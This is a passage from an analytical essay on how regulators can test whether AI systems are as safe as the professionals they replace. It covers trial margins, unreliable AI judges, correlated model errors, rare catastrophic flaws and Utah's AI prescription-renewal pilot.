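An AI that causes more harm than professionals can pass an absolute margin if the trial uses easy cases, because these produce little harm in either group. If a trial of 5,000 low-risk cases per group found that professionals harmed 10 people and an AI harmed 20, the upper end of the interval for the difference in harm rates would be about 0.41 percentage points. The AI would pass a margin of 0.5 percentage points despite harming twice as many people, but it would fail a relative margin of 20%.

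A relative margin can also fail to catch a worse AI if the trial includes only easy cases. Suppose professionals and an AI each harm 1.0% of ordinary patients, but among the tenth of patients with complicated cases, the professionals harm 11% and the AI harms 20%. Across all patients, the rates are 2.0% and 2.9%, so the AI should fail. In a trial of ordinary patients only, both rates would be 1.0%, and the trial could not detect the difference.

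*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with clinicians at reading medical images. Only six tested the AI in a real clinical setting, and the typical study compared it with four experts. Still, 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to the clinicians.

The review also describes a Chinese system that diagnosed cataracts in children and recommended treatment. In a non-randomised study, its accuracy was 98% for diagnosis and 93% for treatment. In a randomised trial with 350 children, the figures were 87% and 71%, compared with 99% and 97% for senior consultants. On its own, the first study would have suggested the system was nearly as good as a consultant. These systems are old, but an easy test would be no more informative with a better model.

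Researchers sometimes remove the hard cases for good reasons. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) compares an AI agent with six clinicians at deciding which remotely monitored patients need attention. To treat the agent and each clinician alike, the researchers scored both against two other reviewers and left out any case on which those two disagreed. This removed 35.6% to 46.0% of each clinician's 250 cases. The comparison is fair on the remaining cases, but one would expect a weaker system to go wrong on the ambiguous ones that were removed.

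The loss can be just as large when experts seem to agree most of the time. In the recordings of newborn babies described earlier, all three experts gave the same answer for about 91% of the samples, but mostly they agreed that there was no seizure. Figures reported by Kljajic and colleagues imply that the experts disagreed on 47% of the samples in which at least one of them saw a seizure. An investigator who kept only the unanimous samples would discard nearly half of the possible seizures.

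### Agreement in place of outcomes

Harm may take years to appear, so investigators often check whether the AI agrees with a clinician instead, as in Utah's prescription pilot. An AI can agree with clinicians at a high rate and still miss every case that matters. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 clinical notes. An AI judge (a model that grades another system's output) checks whether each note includes an instruction to seek emergency care. It misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90. That means it found 90% of the unsafe notes if there were 50 of them, but none if there were only five.

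This also happens in practice. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric advice system in which AI judges, told to give a pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Comparing only final answers can also miss unsafe decisions made along the way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems step by step. At each step, the system chose tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient, using only the information available by then. In the hospital cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that clinicians considered potentially unsafe.

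OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. Gemma-3-27B was right about the diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but also made unsafe decisions more often in reaching it, so a trial that scored only diagnoses would have favoured Gemma even though it was less safe.

### The tender system

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a pilot in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replaced one of the two human reviewers who normally assess government tenders. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the researchers measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent with each other. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human with the AI, and the study found the AI-assisted process no worse.

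Treating the two sets of reviews as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.030 × 0.970 / 200 + 0.028 × 0.972 / 200) ≈ 0.0168, or 1.68 percentage points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 points. The AI might have cut inconsistency to almost nothing or roughly doubled it, from 3.0% to 6.1%. Both pairs reviewed the same tenders, so a paired analysis could give a narrower interval if they tended to be inconsistent on the same ones. The rates also can't be simple proportions of the 200 tenders, since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. If they are averages over several scores per tender, the data contained somewhat more information than the calculation assumes.

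The researchers also set a limit of 5% in advance, but they compared it with the AI pair's own rate of 2.8%, so it was a ceiling on that rate rather than a margin for the difference between pairs. A simple 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.5% to 5.1%, which extends slightly above the ceiling. As a margin, 5 percentage points would have allowed inconsistency to rise from 3.0% to 8.0%. For a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of one percentage point, the researchers would have needed about 6,100 tenders for each pair.

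The test measured whether reviewers agreed, not whether they were right, and more tenders would not have changed that. Two reviewers who both undervalue bids from small firms would still agree with each other. The synthetic tenders may also have been clearer than real ones, in which case any two competent reviewers would have agreed on them. The researchers sensibly didn't train the AI on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

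### When raters disagree about harm

Asking raters to judge harm directly seems better than measuring agreement, but it works only if they can recognise harm. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate every decision in their audit, then had three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently score a sample. The final score was usually the median of the three, but senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

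The AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' reference standard. Even when the judge rated the potential harm as severe, the reference standard's rating was lower 71.0% of the time.

The annotators disagreed too, most of all about harm. On the same kind of scale as in the seizure study, their agreement was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on whether a decision was clinically valid and 0.23 on how much harm it could do. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16. The procedure behind the 23.5% figure was careful, but different clinicians might well have produced a different figure.

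The judge's agreement with the reference standard was 0.21. Together with the two percentages, this implies that the judge flagged about 72% of the decisions that the clinicians considered potentially unsafe, and about 43% of the others. A regulator can work out what such a judge would do to a trial. Suppose professionals and an AI each handle 5,000 cases, and the AI really causes 50% more harm:

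| | Professionals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 100 | 150 |
| Harmful decisions that the judge flags | 72 | 108 |
| Harmless decisions that the judge flags | 2,107 | 2,086 |
| Total flagged | 2,179 | 2,194 |

The ratio of the totals is 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.05. The AI easily meets a relative margin of 20%, because false alarms make up nearly all of both totals and make the difference small by comparison. With an absolute margin of half a point, the false alarms would make the margin harder for the developer to meet, because they widen the interval to between −1.6 and +2.2 points.

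Vaccine researchers have the same problem. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes studies that counted COVID-19 hospitalizations using billing data. The counts included people admitted for other reasons who happened to test positive. Both the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups included such people, so the vaccines looked less effective than they were.

Missed harm, by contrast, mainly distorts the absolute difference between the two rates. If reviewers find only 40% of harmful decisions and raise no false alarms, true rates of 2.0% and 3.0% appear as 0.8% and 1.2%. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference shrinks from 1.0 percentage point to 0.4, so a large enough trial would pass the AI on a half-point margin. A regulator is better protected if it sets both a relative and an absolute margin, because false alarms mainly weaken the relative margin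 and missed harm mainly weakens the absolute one. A system can also get under a fixed ceiling if reviewers miss enough harm.

These calculations assume that the judge makes the same mistakes about both groups, but it may not. Abou Mrad and colleagues list known biases of AI judges, including preferences for longer answers and for models from their own family. These biases could favour an AI over a doctor who writes briefly.

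AI judges can also miss genuine errors, so a regulator cannot assume that they exaggerate harm. *One note in three* (2026) reports on AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. A strict panel of AI judges did not confirm some apparent errors that it had rated as prominent. Clinicians reviewed 13 of these and found all 13 genuine. In one, the doctor had speculated about a medicine and the patient had given an ambiguous "yes", and the scribe recorded the medicine as current medication. One of the two clinicians had designed the test. The other, who was independent, reviewed four of the cases and reached the same verdict on each.

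### People who correct the AI

The European Medicines Agency warns about a similar problem with additional medicines. Patients on a weaker drug may take more of another medicine to make up for it. If investigators compare only final outcomes, the two groups look alike and the weaker drug may pass. This is a mistake if the regulator wants to compare the drugs alone, but the extra medicines may belong in the comparison if it wants to compare whole treatment plans.

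Human reviewers can hide an AI's errors in a trial, just as extra medicine can hide the weakness of a drug. Suppose an AI's recommendations would harm 6.0% of patients, but a doctor reads each one and stops two-thirds of the harmful ones. The trial would then find harm in 2.0% of patients, the same rate as for doctors working alone. That rate is accurate for a hospital that keeps the doctor, but a hospital that uses the AI alone will have three times as much harm as the trial found.

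Reviewers may correct many AI errors without leaving much trace. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical notes. An investigator who read only the notes would have missed the other 48.

Corrections can also cause harm. Chen and colleagues took 150 cases in which an AI had made an error and continued each one with different kinds of feedback. The AI fixed the error 24.8% of the time when it was only told to reconsider, and 73.6% of the time when it was told what the problem was and what to do instead. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the simple requests to reconsider. A corrected AI's record is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform alone, even if somebody counts the corrections.

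### Checks that investigators can build in

Investigators can test whether a comparison would detect a difference by planting cases with known answers. Researchers have tested AI judges this way, by removing a fact from a clinical note and asking the judge to compare the note with the original consultation. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, eight judge designs could distinguish these notes from intact ones little better than chance, although they detected added or altered facts well. Telling the judges to check for completeness hardly helped. They improved only when they checked each fact in the transcript separately.

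The same method would suit comparing an AI with the people it might replace. In the tender trial, the researchers could have left a compulsory document out of some bids and counted how many each pair caught. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, though, and developers can learn to look for them. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore propose a sealed set of cases that has never informed development, assessors who don't know which system produced an answer, and criteria fixed in advance. They add that a sealed set stops being independent once its results guide revisions.

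Adding a deliberately weaker system as a third arm tests whether the trial as a whole can detect a difference. If the weaker system also passes, passing means little. Kljajic and colleagues simulated inaccurate raters, which provided this check on their tests of expert equivalence. Two tests that compared raters in pairs passed nearly all of the inaccurate raters, even though both were formal non-inferiority tests with a margin.

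With real cases, a developer could use an old model as the weak arm, or the current model with half of each file missing. The NOHARM study used an imaginary adviser who did nothing for a similar purpose, but such an adviser is very easy to outperform. A more useful weak arm would be worse than professionals by slightly more than the margin, because the trial has to detect a loss of that size.

Checking the human arm against past performance is the method drug regulators already expect. It often turns up a discrepancy, like the overestimated event rates in the heart trials described earlier, but explaining the discrepancy is harder. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* points out that fewer events than expected may mean that the existing treatment works better than people thought. If professionals who usually harm 2.0% of people harm only 0.8% in a trial,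 the cases may have been easy, the investigators may have missed some harm, or the professionals may have taken more care than usual. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need a record of how difficult the cases were.

Human corrections can hide an AI's errors, so investigators can analyse what the AI decided before anyone intervened. Waymo did this in its early tests, when most of its cars had a trained operator behind the wheel. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, report 18 actual contacts with other vehicles or people in just over 6.1 million miles. For each time an operator took over, the company also simulated what would have happened otherwise, and found another 29 contacts. Five of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag went off or would have done, occurred only in simulation, so a count of real crashes would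 have missed them.

Waymo's simulations depended on its own model of how other people on the road would react, and Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive. Similarly, *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) classified the mistakes that led safety drivers to take over from people steering cars remotely, but couldn't establish which mistakes would have become dangerous.

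For written work, this check takes little effort, because a hospital or benefits office can save the AI's draft before a human sees it. But nobody acted on the uncorrected draft, so investigators have to ask raters how much harm it would have done, and this is the question raters agree on least. It seems best to report both the harm that reached people and the rated harm in the uncorrected drafts, and to use the rated harm for any decision about removing the reviewer.

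Sometimes nobody can show that a trial had assay sensitivity. If this is already in doubt at the planning stage and a placebo group isn't feasible, the European Medicines Agency says the only option may be a trial to show that the new drug is better than the old one. A regulator could likewise require an AI to be demonstrably safer than the professionals. Mixed-up groups, easy cases and false alarms would then make the developer's task harder instead of easier, although an attentive human reviewer could still make the AI look safer than it is. As with any margin of zero, systems that only match the professionals would nearly always fail this test, even if they could reach people who now see no professional.

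## Rare and catastrophic failures

The trials discussed so far measure harms that happen often enough for a trial to count them. An AI system could pass all of these trials and still have a flaw that kills one patient in 100,000. It could also have a flaw that does nothing for years and then, when a new drug or a new claim form appears, harms a large share of the people the system deals with. A trial of 5,000 cases would probably reveal neither flaw.

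### What a flawless record rules out

Suppose an AI system handles n cases and nobody dies. If the true death rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore the one for which:

e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

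Under the rule of three, if n independent cases pass without an event, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Five thousand cases without a death therefore rule out a death rate above 0.06% at that confidence level. In a service with 10 million cases a year, a 0.06% death rate would still mean 6,000 deaths a year.

It takes many more cases to compare the system with professionals. If professionals cause some harm in 1 case in 10,000, and the regulator wants to rule out a 20% increase, the formula used earlier for diabetes drugs gives the number of events the trial needs. For an 80% chance of passing a system exactly as safe as the professionals, it is:

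4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.20)² ≈ 940

The trial would need about 470 events, and so 4.7 million cases, in each group. MASAI, the breast-screening trial, had about 53,000 women per group. Ruling out even a doubling of the harm would require about 330,000 cases per group. A developer might ask for a wider margin because a trial that large isn't feasible, but the European Medicines Agency does not accept that reason from drug companies.

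### The miles needed to prove a fatality rate

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than this.

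A fleet that has some fatal crashes has to drive much further to show that it is safer than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which later reworked the calculation, estimated that a fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human one would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it was safer. About 43 people would have died by then. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the test fleets of the time would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances, and concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving alone.

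Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million that is the shortest of these distances, though mostly while carrying paying passengers rather than before release. But 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and Waymo has had three crashes that caused death or serious injury, which it counts together. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three deaths would raise it to about 710 million. The human rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's figures are for city streets.

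### Why AI changes the shape of harm

Because copies of one model share its flaws, the harm they cause can vary far more from year to year than the harm professionals cause. If 10,000 professionals each handle 1,000 cases a year and harm 2.0% of the people they serve, they harm about 200,000 people a year. If their mistakes are independent, the total will usually be within 900 of that figure.

Ten thousand copies of one model could harm the same number of people per year, on average, as ten thousand professionals, but harm slightly fewer in most years and far more in a year when the model misunderstands a new drug. Professionals also share some mistakes because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, but they don't all apply a mistaken guideline in the same way.

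An obvious remedy is to have a second, different model check the first. Aircraft engineers do something similar with hardware, and in the 1980s some hoped it would work for software if separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In that test, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of them. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, in which case any two would have failed together on about one input in two million.

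Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why versions of a program written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, even if the teams share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, and one version's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

When two models find the same cases hard, they can both fail far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose 99% of cases are easy and each model gets 0.1% of them wrong, while 1% are hard and each model gets half of them wrong. Each model's overall error rate is about 0.6%. If errors were independent across all cases, both models would be wrong in about 36 cases per million. If errors are independent only within each group, both are wrong in about 2,500 per million, nearly all of them hard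 cases.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

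These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often a second model would have caught the first one's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, which is how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Identical wrong answers are the dangerous case for a hospital, because two different wrong answers at least alert somebody that the models disagree.

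A vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models probably outvoted better ones on some questions, which would explain part of the gap. But models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

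A model's confidence is also an unreliable warning of error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both were usually highly confident. The sample was small, not every overlap was statistically significant, and some of the shared errors may be faults in the questions. Exam questions are also a limited guide to professional work. Still, people who rely on a second model should not assume that its errors are independent without testing this.

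### A flaw that nobody has seen

Suppose an AI system replaces the professionals in a service that handles 10 million cases a year. It prevents 2,000 routine harms a year, which a large trial could establish. It may also have a shared flaw that would harm 500,000 people, or 5% of those it serves, before anyone stopped it. On average, the system does more good than harm only if the yearly probability of that failure is below 2,000/500,000, or 0.4%.

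| Yearly probability of the failure | People it harms per year, on average | Net effect, on average | Chance of ten years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,500 fewer people harmed | 99% |
| 0.4% | 2,000 | None | 96% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 3,000 more people harmed | 90% |
| 5% | 25,000 | 23,000 more people harmed | 60% |

If the yearly probability of a disaster is 1%, the system is a bad replacement. Yet there is a 90% chance that, after ten years, officials will have seen it prevent 20,000 harms without a disaster.

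Ruling out an annual probability of 0.4% by observation alone would take about 3/0.004, or 750, flawless years. The calculation counts years rather than cases, even though each year contains 10 million of them, because the rule of three requires independent trials and the cases within a year are not independent with respect to this flaw. If the trigger is a new drug, 10 million cases from a year without the drug provide no more evidence about the flaw than one case does.

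Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system should give it a 50:50 chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After ten years without a failure, this observer would put the probability of a failure in the eleventh at 1/11, or 9%. Their example of a long good record is the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

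### A separate ceiling for catastrophe

The calculation above lets routine gains offset catastrophic risk. An AI system that prevented 20,000 routine harms a year instead of 2,000 could have a 4% yearly chance of harming half a million people before its expected harm equaled the harm it prevented. Some people would forbid this trade by setting a separate ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe, which a system would have to stay below however well it did otherwise.

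The main advantage of a separate ceiling on catastrophic risk is that it keeps the measured routine gain apart from a guess about catastrophes. A regulator can know the routine gain to within a few hundred people but have almost no idea whether the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01% or 5%. Adding the two together tends to make the total look more reliable than it is, because one of the figures is precise.

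A fixed ceiling on the yearly probability of a catastrophic failure can block a system that would reduce harm. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out a system with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, though that system would spare 1,500 people a year on average. Nobody could show by observation that a system met the limit, since that would take 30,000 years without such a failure.

Regulators have sometimes set a strict limit on failures and accepted weaker evidence that it is met. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and complained that requirements had become stricter without matching progress in testing whether systems meet them. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while the limit for a proposed new British reactor was once in a billion.

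They suggest that regulators could instead set a less strict requirement for some systems, at least at first, and say openly that this is a political decision about acceptable risk. This may resemble the achievable margin that the European Medicines Agency rejects, except that the regulator would admit it was accepting more risk rather than present a convenient limit as a safe one.

### Evidence from before release

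If observation can't show that a system meets the ceiling, most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. One source is faster testing, which works when a system rarely receives inputs in use but can be tested on each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing to show the reliability required of it. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years.

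Many professional decisions are slow in this sense. A benefits office could run an AI system on three million stored claims in a few days and, if it found no serious error, rule out an error rate above one in a million for claims of that kind. But someone has to know the right answer to each claim. Littlewood and Strigini observe that when simulation makes long tests practical, the doubt shifts from whether the test is long enough to whether it is trustworthy. Stored claims also can't include a form the government hasn't introduced yet.

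Another source is confidence in the design. Zhao and colleagues developed a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that combines this confidence with a record of failure-free driving. Bayesian statisticians start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence arrives. Normally they have to state how likely every possible rate is, which few assessors can honestly do. The conservative method requires only the assessor's degree of confidence that the car meets its engineering goal and the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. It then uses the beliefs compatible with those two inputs that give the least favourable result.

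After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the death rate is no higher than p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the engineering goal, which must be stricter than p, and θ is how confident the assessor is, before the driving starts, that the car meets this goal. The formula is based on the worst case, in which a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only just worse than p, which makes it hard to tell from an acceptable one.

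If a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that it has succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people. That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

The assessor needs fewer test miles mostly because of their high starting confidence. The 69 million miles raise that confidence only from 90% to 95%. By the same formula, an assessor who started at 50% would need about 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure, and one who started at 95% would not need to test the cars.

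Starting at 90% is hard to justify. Under a rule in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n attempts should put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need eight earlier systems, all built in the same way and all known to have met the goal. No developer of self-driving cars has eight systems known to be 100 times safer than people.

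A single death also greatly increases the distance the method requires, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion with the same 90% starting belief. This is because the starting belief is compatible with a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible. In the worst case, one death is therefore strong evidence that the car isn't that safe.

Software updates also make safety harder to demonstrate. If version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no worse, version B needs another 19 million such miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than version A drove. A company that updates its software every few weeks would hardly ever complete the required miles before the next update.

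All these figures assume that one mile's outcome doesn't affect the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that a car that has had some failures needs more driving, especially if the failures came one after another. One of the car study's authors wrote in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and still depend heavily on prior confidence.

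Suppose an assessor of the service with 10 million cases starts out 90% confident that the yearly probability of the catastrophe is at most 0.004%, a hundredth of the break-even figure. By the formula, they need about 190 flawless years instead of 750 to be 95% confident that it is below 0.4%. Even then, they wouldn't know that the system does more good than harm. If the remaining 5% of their belief is that the probability is 10% a year, this alone adds 0.5 percentage points to the average probability, which puts it above the break-even figure.

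So the argument has to rest almost entirely on the design. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the learned parts of a car with simpler safety systems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check the simpler systems more thoroughly. An AI doctor could similarly have a fixed limit on the dose of each drug. The limit would reduce the harm from some flaws that nobody had thought of, though it would not prevent every shared flaw.

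### Limiting how much one model handles

A regulator could also limit the size of a catastrophe by capping the number of cases one model handles, though this wouldn't make the model any better on average. If a model is allowed to handle only 1 million of the 10 million cases, its flaw can harm at most 50,000 people. But it then prevents only 200 routine harms a year, so the break-even probability is still 0.4%.

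The other 9 million cases could go to nine different models. If each of the ten had an independent 0.4% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a year would rise to about 4%, but each failure would harm a tenth as many people. Ten models would also accumulate experience ten times as fast. If they were all equally likely to fail, 75 calendar years without a failure would be enough to rule out a yearly probability of 0.4%. All of this depends on the models failing independently, which the measurements of language models give little reason to expect.

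Testing whether versions of a program fail independently runs into the original problem, which is that the failures are too rare to observe in a practical test. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run them for 100 years, probably never see a joint failure, and be tempted to conclude that the versions were independent.

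Diversity can still help. Littlewood and Strigini reported that using different versions of a program increased reliability in experiments, though by much less than if the versions had failed independently. If a second model caught half the cases in which the first model's flaw would cause harm, the disaster would harm 250,000 people and the break-even probability would double to 0.8%.

Second opinions protect people less when AI replaces human professionals. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

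Human professionals are probably a more independent fallback than another model, but they are slow and costly to keep. If the regulator reserved a tenth of all cases for them, the AI would prevent 1,800 routine harms a year instead of 2,000. With a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, reserving those cases would avoid 50 harms a year on average, because the AI's flaw couldn't affect them. To offset the remaining 150, the professionals would also have to protect about a third of the catastrophe's other potential victims.

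That would be difficult if the AI had to be switched off, because a tenth of the workforce would face ten times its usual number of cases. They could perhaps deal with the urgent ones. They would also need to know that something was wrong, and people who no longer see most of the cases might not notice a flaw that produces plausible mistakes.

### Should one disaster count for more than many small harms?

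The shared flaw has a yearly probability of 0.4%, so it harms 2,000 people a year on average. Is this worse than a service that harms 2,000 people every year, one at a time? Each person's risk is 0.02% a year in both cases.

People who think the disaster is worse sometimes want regulators to use severity weights. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* discusses proposals to count an accident with N deaths as N raised to some power α. If α is greater than 1, one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total. Applied to the 500,000 people in the example, the choice of α makes an enormous difference:

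| α | Weight on each person harmed in the disaster | Break-even yearly probability | Flawless years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.4% | 750 |
| 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.11% | 2,800 |
| 1.2 | 14 | 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 707 | 0.0006% | 530,000 |

A regulator would have trouble justifying 1.1 over 1.2, yet the choice changes the permitted probability almost fourfold. The paper argues that no formula based only on the number of deaths is adequate, partly because accidents also signal future trouble. A crash that kills one person but exposes a fault in every car may matter more than a bus accident that kills 20 and reveals nothing new.

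There are still good reasons to fear large disasters. Half a million people injured at once would overwhelm hospitals, so many would recover less well than if they had been injured at different times. Others might stop using the service and be harmed by going without care. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives some weight to such concerns at sites that store dangerous chemicals. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that decisions on safety measures should reflect the prospect of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

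The argument against giving catastrophes extra weight is that doing so causes deaths elsewhere. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* suggests that more of them died on the roads as a result than passengers died on the four hijacked planes. It is also unclear whether the public wants catastrophes to get extra weight. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies of how people choose between risks with the same average loss, and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophes than for one. HSE's policy, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, is not to enforce reductions in risk when the only concern is the number of people who might be harmed together.

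The opponents seem to have the better argument about weights, and the supporters about consequences. If a disaster would fill hospitals or drive people away from care, a regulator can estimate the extra harm and include it in the total, without deciding that a death matters more because others died the same day. The estimate would be rough, but people could use evidence to dispute it, which they can hardly do with α.

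Giving the disaster any more weight than that can mean more people are harmed on average. A regulator that counted everyone harmed in the disaster twice would reject an AI system with a 0.3% yearly chance of catastrophe, even though it would spare an average of 500 people a year from harm.

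## Staged permission and monitoring after release

No feasible trial can rule out the rarest harms, so some regulators have begun to grant AI systems limited permission, watch how they perform, and widen or withdraw the permission accordingly. In September 2026 the British commission on medical AI proposed authorising medical AI systems in stages, much as learner drivers are supervised before they drive alone. The UN regulations on automated driving adopted in June also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after release.

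Utah is already trying this approach. In January 2026, the state announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

American law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) explains. Utah waived its own rules under a 2024 law that lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a limited time so that a company can test its technology. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot.

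The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The parties have signed it, although its title still calls it a draft. The state will not take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals, or against clinicians merely because they are named as the prescriber on those renewals. Patients keep any right they have to sue. The waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

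The AI may renew about 190 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A renewal costs the patient $4 and works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription.
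3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires.
4. If the case fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor.

Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | What doctors check |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
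| From then on | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. Other accounts, including Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) and Deseret News (2026), report 250 renewals in each class of drug. Deseret News puts the number of classes at nine, so doctors would have to check 2,250 renewals before the second stage could begin if the count is per class. The office may have changed the rule, since its director can amend the plan in writing.

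### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it began. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, pointed out that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

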